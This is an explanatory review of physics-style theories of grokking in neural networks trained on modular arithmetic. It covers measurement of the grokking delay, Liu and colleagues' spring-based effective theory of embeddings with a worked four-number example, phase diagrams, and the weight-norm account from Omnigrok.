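# Physics-style theories of how neural networks learn algorithmic tasks

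## Grokking and what a physics-style theory of it should predict

Grokking is a pattern sometimes seen when training neural networks. The network answers its training examples correctly early on, but becomes accurate on unseen examples only much later, sometimes after hundreds of times more training. A neural network is a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the outputs match a set of examples. Success on examples outside that set is called generalisation. Practitioners usually expect generalisation either to improve as the network fits the training data or to stop improving permanently.

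A group based mostly at OpenAI reported grokking in January 2022 and took the name from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where to grok something means to understand it completely. Since then, several groups have tried to explain it roughly as a physicist would explain why a solid melts. They choose a few quantities, write simple equations for them, and calculate when a network should generalise and how many examples it should need.

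### The original experiment

The tasks come mainly from modular arithmetic, which works like a clock. Five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock, because the count starts again after twelve. In general, (a + b) mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number p, the modulus. With p = 5 there are 25 possible sums. Fifteen are shown in the table below, and the other ten are hidden.

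| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | ? | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 | ? |
| **2** | ? | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | ? | ? | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | ? | 0 | ? | 2 | ? |

If the visible cells are the training examples, the training fraction is 60%. A program could store those fifteen answers and still be unable to answer the other ten. A person can fill the gaps easily. The cell for 1 + 4 is blank, but 4 + 1 = 0 is visible and order doesn't matter. The top row is missing only a 3. Anyone who recognises addition on a five-hour clock can complete the whole table at once.

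The task is harder for the network than for the reader, because the network does not receive digits. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, presented every number as an abstract symbol, so nothing in the input marks 3 as closer to 4 than to 90. The network could learn how the symbols relate only from the equations in which they occur. Because the symbols carry no numerical information, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime p is, up to renaming, the same task as adding modulo p − 1.

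Their network was a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters. For each run they trained it on a random fraction of all possible equations and held back the rest. Their best-known run used division modulo 97 and trained on half of the equations. Training accuracy came close to 100% in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-back equations hardly moved until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. The loss on those equations, an error measure that penalises confident wrong answers, grew between step 100 and step 100,000. Anyone checking the run halfway through that stretch would have seen ordinary overfitting, where a network fits only its training data, and would probably have stopped the run.

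With plenty of training data, training and test accuracy rise more or less together. A gap opens between them as the training fraction approaches the smallest one at which the network still generalises within the allotted number of steps. Power and colleagues measured this on a table of permutations of five objects, with seven runs per setting. At training fractions between 25% and 30%, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40–50%, which compounds to five to eight times as much training at 25% as at 30%. The time needed to fit the training examples stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and, if anything, fell. Over a range of training fractions, having less data delayed generalisation but final accuracy still reached 100%, whereas in most learning problems a smaller training set gives a worse result however long one trains. For some rules,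 such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network failed to generalise within the allotted steps even with 95% of the table.

### Putting a number on the delay

Testing a theory that predicts when grokking happens requires a way to measure that time. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, use a definition that is now common. The memorisation time is the first step at which training accuracy reaches 99%, the grokking time is the first step at which test accuracy reaches 99%, and the grokking delay is the difference. They trained a simple two-layer network on 1,882 of the 9,409 (97²) input pairs for addition modulo 97. The network fitted the training pairs by step 1,000 and passed 99% accuracy on the rest at step 33,000, a delay of 32,000 steps.

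In between, test accuracy stayed at about 20% for thousands of steps. Manir and Rupa describe this as near chance, but guessing among 97 answers would score about 1%. More likely, the plateau arises because their network first adds the representations of a and b, which makes a + b and b + a the same input. The training set contains a fifth of all pairs, so about a fifth of the test pairs appear there in reverse order, and a network that had only memorised the training set would score close to 20%. A plateau above chance is therefore poor evidence that a network has begun to find the rule.

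The delay also varies widely between runs that differ only in their random starting point. In five such runs, Manir and Rupa recorded delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, while the fifth run had not generalised after 400,000. Their reported mean of 72,000 leaves out the fifth run and is far from each of the other four delays. Ootani (2026), in *Small Enough to Know Everything*, argues for treating a run that has not generalised by the end as a medical statistician treats a patient who outlives the study, as a case where the event has not happened yet but still might. Ootani also reports that a change in the computer's floating-point arithmetic alone flipped the outcome for 16–19% of starting points, while the overall share of successful runs stayed statistically the same. If that holds generally, a theory should predict how often runs generalise and how long they typically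 take, but should not be expected to predict the outcome of a single run.

### How training moves the parameters

Most of the theories start from the rule by which training changes a network. The loss, L, is a single number that measures how wrong the network's answers on the training examples are. Its gradient, ∇L, lists how steeply the loss would rise with each parameter. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction, and repeats:

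θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the parameters, t is the step number, and the learning rate η sets the size of each step. Practical methods such as Adam, which Power and colleagues used, modify this rule by scaling the step separately for each parameter.

Weight decay adds a steady shrinkage, with a strength λ:

θ(t+1) = (1 − ηλ)θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

In most of their experiments, Power and colleagues set η = 0.001 and λ = 1, so weight decay shrank each parameter by 0.1% at every step. With no gradient to oppose this, a parameter would halve in about 700 steps. The natural measure of this shrinkage is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. Of the interventions they compared, weight decay helped most, more than halving the data needed relative to most of the others. It is not essential, however, and they ran the million-step division experiment without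 it to show how late generalisation can begin.

Discrete steps are awkward to do mathematics with, so theorists often let η shrink towards zero. The steps then merge into a continuous motion called gradient flow,

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) − λθ,

in which one unit of time corresponds to 1/η steps. The physical picture is a bead sinking through honey along a hilly surface, where the slope sets the bead's speed and momentum plays no part. What gradient flow leaves out (finite steps, the noise from training on small batches, the rescaling in Adam) may matter in a real run, and a result derived from it needs checking against one.

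To do arithmetic on symbols, a network first turns each one into a list of adjustable numbers called an embedding. Manir and Rupa's baseline network uses 256 numbers per symbol. Embeddings start random and change during training like any other parameter. Power and colleagues plotted the corresponding vectors at the output end of a network trained on modular addition and found that they formed a ring, the shape of a clock face.

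An interpolating solution is a setting of the parameters that fits every training example exactly, and these networks have a vast number of them. Power and colleagues scrambled the answers to as many as 3,000 training equations, and the networks still reached 100% training accuracy. So some interpolating solutions amount to a lookup table, while others follow the rule, and both kinds have perfect training accuracy. A theory of grokking has to explain why training reaches a lookup table first, what then moves the parameters to a solution that follows the rule when the network already fits every training example, and how fast they move.

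### Terms borrowed from physics

Magnetised iron loses its magnetism when heated to about 770 °C. Each atom behaves like a tiny magnet. At low temperature, neighbouring atoms line up and their effects add, but enough heat jostles them out of alignment. This example is enough to introduce the physicists' vocabulary.

A toy model is an artificially simple system that still shows the behaviour of interest. The standard toy model of a magnet is the Ising model, a grid of arrows that point only up or down and interact only with their nearest neighbours. It omits almost everything about iron, but in two or more dimensions it still loses its magnetism at a definite temperature. An effective theory simplifies the description of a system without having to simplify the system itself. It gives equations for a few chosen variables, such as the overall alignment of a magnet's atoms, instead of tracking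 each atom. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) brought the term "effective theory" to this subject in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, with equations for a network's embeddings alone.

The overall alignment is also the magnet's order parameter, a measured quantity that shows which phase the iron is in. It is zero when the iron is hot and nonzero when it is cold. Test accuracy is the natural candidate for a network's order parameter, but it can jump while the underlying change is gradual. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained a small network to report whether the first three digits of a thirty-digit string of ones and zeros contain an odd number of ones. Test accuracy rose sharply late in training, but most of the weights had been moving smoothly from the memorising solution to the general one. The jump came when weight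 decay removed the last connections to the 27 irrelevant digits.

A phase diagram shows which phase occurs at which settings. Liu and colleagues drew phase diagrams for small networks, with learning rates and weight decay along the axes, and identified four regions. In "comprehension" the network fits the training data and generalises without much delay, in "grokking" it generalises late, in "memorisation" it never generalises, and in "confusion" it fails to fit even the training data. Pearce and colleagues, who trained more than a thousand networks on their ones-and-zeros task, found similar behaviours as they increased weight decay. With too little, the networks only memorised. With more they grokked, with more still they generalised straight away, and with too much they learned nothing.

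In physics, a phase transition is a change between phases that becomes sharp as the system grows large. A cluster of a few dozen atoms would lose its magnetism gradually over a range of temperatures. A steep rise in test accuracy within a single run is therefore not enough to establish a phase transition in this sense. To establish one, researchers have to vary a setting, such as the fraction of data used for training, over many runs and check that the change in outcome gets sharper with a larger modulus or a larger network.

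### Why arithmetic tables suit the purpose

Neural networks suit a physics-style approach. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that the equations of motion are known in advance, since the researcher wrote them, and that every weight and gradient can be recorded. They see complexity as the obstacle, and much of it comes from the data, because nobody can write down the rule that generates photographs or English prose.

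For an arithmetic table, the correct rule and every possible input are known, so a researcher can test a network on the entire table instead of estimating its accuracy from a sample. The researcher can also calculate the best score any learner could reach, and can tell whether the training data contained enough information to work out an answer the network got wrong. Ootani hid whole rows of a ten-by-ten addition table, so that the training data contained no information about certain cells, and computed ceilings on test accuracy of 100%, 71%, 43% and 14% for zero, one, two and three hidden rows. None of the 144 runs beat its ceiling by a statistically significant margin.

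The runs are also short. Manir and Rupa's 400,000 steps took about ten minutes on a laptop's graphics processor. The delay varies so widely between runs that a theory of typical times can be tested only if dozens of repetitions are practical.

### Liu's case for physics-like theories

Ziming Liu, first author of the phase-diagram paper, gives the fullest statement of the method in a series of essays. In *A Good ML Theory is Like Physics*, Liu (2023) uses "physics" to mean a habit of mind more than any borrowed equation: staying close to what networks really do, keeping only the variables that matter, asking how a state came about over time, preferring a clear mental picture to rigour, and designing controlled experiments. On this account, a good theory compresses past observations and makes risky predictions about new ones. Liu's example is the claim that the time to generalise is inversely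 proportional to λ. It looked too simple to be true, but experiments then confirmed it.

Liu (2026), in *Physics of AI*, counts a prediction as a success when it is "broadly consistent" with new experiments, and allows that matching the trend is sometimes enough. For grokking, matching the trend is a weak test, because almost any reasonable account implies that more training data brings earlier generalisation. The inverse law in λ is a stronger prediction, because finding a power of −2 or an exponential instead would have refuted it.

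Another worry is that a toy model may show delayed generalisation for reasons specific to that model, and so explain nothing about other networks. In *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, Liu (2026) proposes interpolating between the toy model and the real system through a chain of intermediate cases, changing one feature at a time. The network and the data can be simplified independently, so one can train a large image network on ten pictures, or a tiny network on complicated data. If the behaviour changes at some point along the chain, that is the place to study. This is sensible advice, but it answers the objection only where someone has built the chain.

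Liu's other reply, in *What's the difference* (2026), is harder to assess. Liu suggests that an effect found in small networks may fade in large ones, but bets that it will grow or turn into a different effect. If turning into a different effect counts in favour of the toy model, almost any outcome does, unless the theory specifies the new effect beforehand. Liu is more modest in *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts* (2025), which compares the field to astronomy in the time of Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets before Kepler found their laws and Newton explained them.

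There is some direct evidence on this objection. Ootani took three regularities found in networks of 12,000 parameters, fixed in advance what would count as confirmation, and measured them again at 1 million and 50 million parameters. The accuracy ceilings held, and so did a link between the time to generalise and a measure of how differently a task encodes its two inputs, with a rank correlation of at least 0.75 at every size. The third regularity, that an intermediate weight decay works best, did not reappear even at 12,000 parameters once the networks were trained from scratch. The two regularities that held are calculated from the task alone, while the third depended on how the networks had been trained. Most theories of grokking make claims of this second, more fragile kind. All these runs still used tables of a hundred cells, so the result applies to larger networks but not to richer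 data.

*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) raises the possibility that existing theories work at different levels and describe different aspects of one process. That makes it even more important to know what each theory assumes about the network, the data and the training rule, and whether the experiments it is meant to explain met those assumptions. We also need to know which number it predicts, such as a time, a critical training fraction or an exponent, and whether anyone has tested that number on an ordinary network or only on the simplified system that produced it. Finally, we need to know where each theory fails. For instance, a theory that attributes the whole delay to weight decay still has to account for the million-step run that had none.

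## Number embeddings modelled as interacting particles

In their effective theory, Liu and colleagues treated a network's embedding of each number as a particle that moves during training under forces set by the training examples. They used those forces to calculate how many examples a network needs to generalise and how long it takes to do so.

Their toy network does part of the task by design. It adds the embeddings of the two input numbers and passes the result to a decoder, a small conventional network that turns a vector into an answer:

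output = Dec(Eᵢ + Eⱼ)

Here Eᵢ is the embedding of the number i, and training adjusts both the embeddings and the decoder. The task is to add two numbers from 0 to p − 1, without wrapping around. Since i + j and j + i give the same input, there are p(p + 1)/2 different pairs.

### Why equal sums form parallelograms

The toy network gets unseen sums right because different pairs of embeddings can add up to the same vector. Suppose the training set contains 6 + 8 but not 5 + 9, and the network has learned to output 14 for 6 + 8. If E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈, the decoder receives the same vector for both sums and outputs 14 for 5 + 9 as well. The equation places the four embeddings at the corners of a parallelogram, with 5 and 9 opposite each other.

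Training can produce such parallelograms. If the network perfectly answers two training pairs (i, j) and (m, n) with i + j = m + n, then Dec(Eᵢ + Eⱼ) = Dec(Eₘ + Eₙ). If the decoder is also injective, meaning that it never gives the same output for two different inputs, then Eᵢ + Eⱼ = Eₘ + Eₙ.

Some parallelograms follow from others. The pairs 0 + 4 and 1 + 3 give E₃ − E₀ = E₄ − E₁, while 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 give E₄ − E₁ = E₅ − E₂. Together they imply E₀ + E₅ = E₂ + E₃, so a network trained on 0 + 5 can also answer 2 + 3. With enough of these equations, the only arrangement left is a straight line with equal spacing, Eₖ = a + kb, which satisfies every possible parallelogram equation.

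Liu and colleagues measure progress towards the line with a representation quality index, the fraction of possible equal-sum parallelograms that the embeddings form, within a small tolerance. An evenly spaced line scores 1, and random embeddings almost always score 0. In two example runs with eleven numbers and two-dimensional embeddings, a network that had only memorised scored 0.0 with 10% test accuracy, while one that had generalised scored 0.6 with 90%.

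They also predicted accuracy from the embeddings alone, counting a pair as correct if it was in the training set or formed a parallelogram with a training pair. For ten numbers with one-dimensional embeddings, the predictions agreed well with the measured accuracy. The index is less useful in many dimensions, because embeddings can form a perfect line along one direction and be scattered along the others. The index is then near zero, even though a decoder that ignores the other directions would generalise.

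### From springs to an equation of motion

The effective theory replaces the network's real loss with a simpler one that depends only on the embeddings:

ℓ = (1/N) Σ |Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|²

The sum runs over the N parallelograms that come directly from two training pairs with equal sums. Each term acts like a spring pulling two summed vectors together. Liu and colleagues divide by the total squared size of the embeddings, Z = Σ|Eₖ|², to get the effective loss ℓ_eff = ℓ/Z, and assume that the embeddings follow its gradient flow, dEₖ/dt = −∂ℓ_eff/∂Eₖ. They apply this to embeddings normalised to zero mean and unit variance.

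The decoder has disappeared from these equations. To justify this, they consider a linear decoder, Dec(x) = Ax + b, trained on squared error. An input x with target y then moves according to dx/dt = −ηAᵀ(Ax + b − y). For a second input x′ with the same target, subtracting one equation from the other cancels both b and y:

d(x − x′)/dt = −ηAᵀA(x − x′)

The two inputs attract each other with a force proportional to their distance, as if joined by a spring. If the decoder learns far more slowly than the embeddings, A stays close to its random starting value. At the usual scale, AᵀA is then roughly the identity matrix, so all the springs have the same constant stiffness. The effective loss therefore describes a network whose decoder is linear and almost stationary.

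Springs alone would pull all the embeddings into a single point, where the network could no longer produce different outputs for different numbers. Dividing by Z prevents this by making ℓ_eff independent of the embeddings' overall scale. The gradient therefore has no component that uniformly expands or contracts them, and Z stays constant. The theory's other conserved quantity is the sum of the embeddings, C = ΣEₖ. Each spring pushes two embeddings one way and two equally hard the other way, so the spring forces cancel in the sum. Strictly, C stays constant only if it starts at zero, as it does for normalised embeddings, because dividing by Z also adds a small push on each embedding in proportion to its position, and these pushes sum to zero only when C is zero.

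Every coordinate of the embeddings obeys the same equations, so one coordinate is enough. Write R = (E₀, …, Eₚ₋₁) for the list of positions, and H for the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ divided by Z. Then ℓ_eff = ½RᵀHR, and the equation of motion is linear:

dR/dt = −HR

This leaves out the term from differentiating Z. That term multiplies all the embeddings by a common factor, which changes the size of the arrangement but not its shape.

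A linear equation of this kind splits into separate patterns of displacement, the eigenvectors of H. Each pattern shrinks as e^(−μt), where μ is its eigenvalue. Put the eigenvalues in increasing order, μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on. The first two are always zero, because shifting or stretching an evenly spaced line breaks no parallelogram. If μ₃ is positive, every departure from the line dies away, and the slowest one shrinks by a factor of e, to 37% of its initial size, in

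n = 1/(μ₃η) steps,

where η is the learning rate of the embeddings. If μ₃ is zero, at least one departure from the line stretches no spring and never decays. The critical training fraction is the point at which μ₃ typically becomes positive, and above it 1/μ₃ sets the grokking time.

Liu and colleagues give this formula in their text but label one figure with half the value, 1/(2μ₃η). The calculation below uses the formula from the text, which follows from the definitions above.

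### Worked example: four numbers

With p = 4 there are ten pairs. Suppose the training set consists of 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 0 + 3 and 1 + 2, a training fraction of 40%. Two of the pairs add up to 2 and two add up to 3, which gives two equations:

E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁

E₀ + E₃ = E₁ + E₂

The first equation puts E₁ halfway between E₀ and E₂. If the gap between neighbours is d, then E₁ = E₀ + d and E₂ = E₀ + 2d, and the second equation gives E₃ = E₀ + 3d. Only E₀ and d remain free, so the four examples force the embeddings into an evenly spaced line.

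To find the time, we write the equations as u·R = 0 and v·R = 0, with u = (1, −2, 1, 0) and v = (1, −1, −1, 1). There are two parallelograms, so ℓ = ½[(u·R)² + (v·R)²]. Unit variance makes Z = 4, so H = ¼(uuᵀ + vvᵀ). Its nonzero eigenvalues depend only on the products u·u = 6, v·v = 4 and u·v = 2, and are (5 ± √5)/4, or about 1.81 and 0.69. So μ₃ ≈ 0.69, and at η = 0.001 the slowest departure from the line shrinks by a factor of e in about 1,450 steps and to 5% of its initial size in about 4,350.

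This calculation counts each parallelogram once and leaves out the trivial comparison of a pair with itself, as Liu and colleagues do when they list the parallelograms for p = 4. Their general definition, read literally, includes the trivial comparisons, which would halve μ₃ here and double the predicted time.

Removing 1 + 2 from the training set leaves only the first equation, so the number 3 can sit anywhere. For example, the positions 0, 1, 2 and 7 satisfy that equation, but they put 0 + 3 at 7 and 1 + 2 at 3, so nothing makes the decoder give the two pairs the same answer. H now has three zero eigenvalues, so μ₃ = 0 and the predicted time is infinite.

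A network can form the line and still be unable to answer some questions. The four original examples fix the line, but they train the decoder only at the points for the sums 2 and 3. The six hidden pairs add up to 0, 1, 4, 4, 5 and 6, so the parallelogram argument doesn't supply the answer to any of them. For the network to answer every pair this way, the training set needs an example of each of the 2p − 1 possible sums and another p − 2 pairs to fix the line, at least 3p − 3 in all. For ten numbers, that is 27 of the 55 pairs, or 49%. Liu and colleagues equate a unique line with perfect generalisation, which holds only if every sum occurs in the training set.

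### Testing the threshold and the times

For p = 10, Liu and colleagues calculated how often a random training set forces the embeddings into an evenly spaced line. The probability rises steeply around a training fraction of 0.4, which is 22 of the 55 pairs. They then trained networks and recorded the number of steps until the quality index passed 0.95, stopping after 10,000 steps. The transition again appeared near 0.4. This is the theory's best result, because the predicted threshold comes from counting equations and has no adjustable constant.

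The threshold is specific to ten numbers, however. The number of examples needed should grow roughly in proportion to p, while the number of pairs grows as p², so the minimum of 3p − 3 examples falls from 49% of the pairs at p = 10 to 6% at p = 97. Liu and colleagues remark that their threshold agrees with the results of Power and colleagues, but those results came from much larger tables, for which the same reasoning would give a different threshold. Liu and colleagues also call the change at 0.4 a phase transition without checking whether it becomes sharper as p grows. Later theories of the data threshold address both points.

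The evidence on timing is weaker. Over 2,000 steps, the calculated paths of ten one-dimensional embeddings resemble those in a trained network, once the network's embeddings are rescaled to mean zero and unit variance. In both cases the embeddings settle into an evenly spaced line after about 3/(μ₃η) steps. Across many training sets, networks with a larger μ₃ also tended to reach a high index sooner. Liu and colleagues describe the agreement as qualitative and attribute the remaining discrepancies to how the effective loss differs from the real one. A stricter test is whether the time is inversely proportional to μ₃. They plotted the points against a line with that slope but did not report a fitted exponent.

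Trained networks usually form fewer parallelograms than an ideal decoder would force. Liu and colleagues trained networks on six of the ten pairs for p = 4, enough for an ideal decoder to force the embeddings onto a line, but many of the networks formed only some of the parallelograms. The arrangements were better when the embeddings learned ten times faster than the decoder than when they learned ten times slower.

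### Four phases of learning

An injective decoder cannot memorise. To memorise 6 + 8 and 5 + 9 separately, a decoder has to send two different vectors to the same answer, and injectivity rules that out. The effective theory therefore predicts when the line forms but not the grokking delay, since it has no memorisation time to subtract. To study the delay, Liu and colleagues varied the training settings and sorted the runs into their four phases by these thresholds:

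| Phase | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Test accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes | under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | yes | yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | yes | no | – |
| Confusion | no | no | – |

The boundary between comprehension and grokking is therefore a convention. For addition with p = 10, the network trained on 45 pairs and was tested on the other ten, so each wrong answer lowered test accuracy by ten percentage points.

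They explain the phases as a competition between the embeddings and the decoder. A fast decoder can learn the right answer for each scattered vector before the embeddings become organised, which results in memorisation. A very slow decoder with fast embeddings eventually generalises, but takes a long time to learn the answers. Comprehension requires the embeddings to learn faster than the decoder, but not too much faster.

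Liu and colleagues fixed the embeddings' learning rate at 0.001 and varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. A fast decoder led to memorisation when weight decay was weak and to the confusion phase when it was strong. Grokking occurred at settings between those that produced comprehension and those that produced memorisation, both for addition and for combining permutations of three objects. They conclude that grokking is a symptom of badly chosen settings. Larger batches and smaller initial embeddings also favoured comprehension, while weight decay on the embeddings made little difference.

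The diagrams fit the spring picture, but the theory doesn't predict where their boundaries lie. It is derived only for the limit where the decoder is almost stationary, and most of the diagram lies outside that limit.

### A transformer and handwritten digits

Liu and colleagues also trained a transformer on addition modulo 53, with 256-dimensional embeddings. In one run, it had perfect training accuracy but only 10% test accuracy after 1,000 steps. By step 20,000 both were perfect, and the embeddings formed a circle when projected onto the two directions in which they varied most. With enough dropout, which switches off random units during training, the transformer generalised in under 1,000 steps and without the delay. Moderate weight decay on the decoder also sped up generalisation considerably, although it had not helped in the toy network. Liu and colleagues suspect that the larger embeddings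 explain the difference.

They tracked the effective dimension of the embeddings, a rough measure of structure that estimates how many directions the embeddings use. Across 100 runs, it rose until the transformer generalised and then dropped. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) reports a similar collapse near the grokking transition, strongest in the deepest hidden layer. The timing of such measurements matters. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) found that complexity measured at the moment of grokking was three to five times its final value, and that measuring it too early could reverse the apparent effect of weight decay.

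When Liu and colleagues projected the random initial embeddings onto the final directions, the circle was already partly visible. This is less surprising because they used 256 dimensions for 53 numbers. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that when embeddings have at least as many dimensions as there are numbers, some projection of random embeddings is almost certain to be a perfect circle.

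Their last experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained a three-layer network on 1,000 images instead of 50,000 and made its initial weights unusually large. The network fitted the training images quickly, but its accuracy on unseen images improved much later. For this task's phase diagram, they lowered the accuracy threshold for generalisation to 60%.

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) examine a run from the follow-up paper *Omnigrok* that used the same recipe, and argue that its delayed generalisation is an artefact. They separated the last layer, which reads out the answer, from the layers that build the representation. During the apparent delay, the representation got worse while the last layer overfitted the training images. With normal initial weights and the full training set, both the delay and the deterioration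 disappeared. The MNIST run is therefore poor evidence that slowly forming structure explains delayed generalisation on images.

Their results on arithmetic, though, favour the gradual picture. Across modular addition, permutations and a task like Pearce and colleagues' ones-and-zeros task, 5% to 50% of the total improvement in the representation of test examples came before test accuracy began to rise. In the spring model too, the embeddings start to move long before they line up.

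### Circles and moving decoders

The toy theory has trouble with modular addition, the task that made grokking famous. If every two pairs with the same sum modulo p had to form a parallelogram, the embeddings would be equally spaced, and p equal steps would lead back to the starting point. Each step would then have to be zero, so all the embeddings would coincide. On the circle that trained networks learn, pairs with the same answer have summed vectors that lie along one line through the centre, at different distances from it. A decoder can map the whole line to one answer, but the effective loss counts the differences in distance as errors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest measuring distance as the decoder does, but this would make the theory depend on the decoder, which it was designed to leave out.

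Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, instead changed the forces. For addition modulo 17 with two-dimensional embeddings, Muşat kept an attraction between summed vectors with the same answer and added a repulsion, which weakens with distance, between those with different answers. A further force aligns summed vectors that share an answer along a common direction, imitating the effect of weight decay on the decoder. Particles simulated with these forces formed grids and circles, as the embeddings of the trained networks did. None of 100 simulations ended in a circle with the alignment force at half its standard strength, compared with 17 at standard strength and 56 at double strength. Muşat derived the forces by a qualitative argument, so these results support the particle picture more than the specific formulas.

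Baek, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *GenEFT*, dropped the assumption of a stationary decoder. They consider two embeddings that ought to coincide, at a separation proportional to c, and a decoder that stretches their difference by a factor a. With learning rates η_E for the embeddings and η_D for the decoder, the equations in one dimension are

da/dt = −2η_D c²a and dc/dt = −η_E a²c.

The quantity a²/(2η_D) − c²/η_E stays constant, so its starting value determines the outcome. If it is positive, c goes to zero, the embeddings merge and the network generalises. If it is negative, a goes to zero first, and the decoder then gives both embeddings the same answer while they remain apart, which is memorisation. Increasing the embeddings' learning rate makes merging more likely, which matches the earlier phase diagrams.

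The experimental support is less clear than the derivation. The predicted probability of merging depends on the ratio η_E/η_D, so on logarithmic axes the boundary between generalisation and memorisation should have slope +1. Baek and colleagues instead write that they expect a slope of −1, and their rule of thumb is that the product of the two rates must stay below about 10⁻⁷. The formula does not imply a limit on the product. Their experiments do confirm that a decoder can be too simple or too complex to generalise. They trained networks on relations among 30 items, such as whether two numbers are equal modulo 3, and found that decoders of intermediate depth did best.

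van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, arrived at similar equations for two nearby data points by assuming only that the encoder and decoder are smooth and flexible. After fitting two constants per network, they matched the paths of the two points in deep networks with several architectures. The match failed when the initial weights were so large that the points started far apart, where the linear approximation no longer holds.

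It is also uncertain whether embeddings have to move. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) found that freezing them suppressed grokking. But when Ding and colleagues froze random embeddings for addition modulo 59, the test loss was sharply lower once the embeddings had more than 59 dimensions, enough for suitable circles to exist from the start. So the particle picture may apply mainly when embeddings have few dimensions. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) notes that no theory then available could explain grokking in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that doesn't use neural networks.

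AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) also give embeddings a central role in *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, but they propose a different mechanism. A network that received the numbers directly as numerical inputs learned modular addition without a delay, while one with learned embeddings grokked. They attribute the delay partly to infrequent updates, since a number's embedding receives a gradient only when that number occurs in the current batch. They also attribute it partly to the multiplication of the embeddings by the next layer's weights, which makes training sensitive to the starting point. Giving the embeddings a higher learning rate sped up generalisation, but Liu and colleagues would predict the same, so this result does not distinguish between the two explanations.

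Later work on modular addition uses frequencies rather than individual numbers as the variables. Ding and colleagues split the embeddings into circles of different frequencies, of which only three to five typically survive training. They found that linear differential equations describe well how the circles change in size. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) follows the frequencies throughout training and describes grokking as a process in which weight decay removes unneeded ones.

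## The weight norm as a clock for delayed generalisation

A few months after the spring model, *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) proposed a simpler theory that tracks only the weight norm, rather than a position for every number. It equates the grokking delay with the time weight decay takes to shrink the norm to a value at which the network generalises. The theory leads to a formula for the delay in training steps, which several groups have since tested. Other researchers dispute that the norm causes the delay, because some networks generalise late while their norm is growing.

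### Two loss curves

The theory starts from measurements of how loss depends on the weight norm. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark trained networks at many fixed norms, rescaling the weights after every step, and recorded the final training and test loss for each norm. Training loss is high when the norm is too small to fit the examples, then drops to almost zero and stays there as the norm grows, so its curve looks like an L. Test loss also falls at first but rises again at large norms, forming a U. The bottom of the U is at w_c, the norm where networks generalise best.

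A network whose weight norm starts well above w_c soon finds a nearby solution that fits the training examples. The gradient of the training loss then almost vanishes, so only weight decay moves the parameters. It slowly pulls the norm down towards w_c, where test accuracy rises. A network whose norm starts at or below w_c should generalise without a delay.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark first checked this on a small network that learned to imitate another network from 100 examples. When its initial weights were twice the usual size, it failed to generalise without weight decay, generalised late with a little weight decay, and sooner with more. When they were half the usual size, it generalised quickly regardless of the weight decay.

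### Deriving the delay

If the gradient is negligible after the memorisation time, the update rule reduces to θ(t+1) = (1 − ηλ)θ(t). Every parameter shrinks by the same factor at each step, and so does the norm w. Counting t from the memorisation time,

w(t) ≈ w_mem e^(−ηλt),

where w_mem is the norm at memorisation. Setting w(t) equal to w_c gives

delay ≈ ln(w_mem/w_c)/(ηλ).

Some later papers use the squared norm, V = w², which shrinks twice as fast, so the same delay is ln(V_mem/V_c)/(2ηλ). Doubling λ halves the delay, while doubling the initial norm w adds only a fixed number of steps, about 700 for η = 0.001 and λ = 1.

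The derivation does not model how the network learns. In a network whose outputs scale with its weights, shrinking all the weights together multiplies every answer's score by the same factor, so the top-scoring answer stays the same. For test accuracy to rise, the gradient must also change the direction of the weights. The formula therefore assumes that this change keeps pace with the shrinking.

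For arithmetic, *Omnigrok* adds a second variable, the disorder of the embeddings, which ranges from an evenly spaced line to random positions. Weight decay first shrinks the norm until the network can barely fit its training examples. Shrinking it further raises the training loss, and reducing that loss makes the embeddings more orderly, because orderly embeddings allow a good fit at a smaller norm. The norm and the disorder then gradually fall together, with the network still barely fitting its examples, until the embeddings form a line. The whole process still takes time proportional to 1/(ηλ).

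This also explains why arithmetic networks grok from ordinary initial weights. With random embeddings, the decoder has to learn on the order of p² separate answers, which takes a larger norm than the structured solution. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 113, the norm rose while the network overfitted, then fell below its initial value as the network generalised. When Liu, Michaud and Tegmark held the norm at 0.8 times its usual initial value throughout training, the delay almost disappeared.

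They tested the inverse law in λ on the same kind of transformer, trained on 30% of the pairs. The law held over roughly two orders of magnitude, although networks consistently took longer from some random starting points than from others. It also held for networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, with initial weights nine times the usual size, when λ was between about 0.1 and 1. With weaker weight decay the networks generalised earlier than predicted, perhaps because gradient descent has a bias of its own towards simple solutions.

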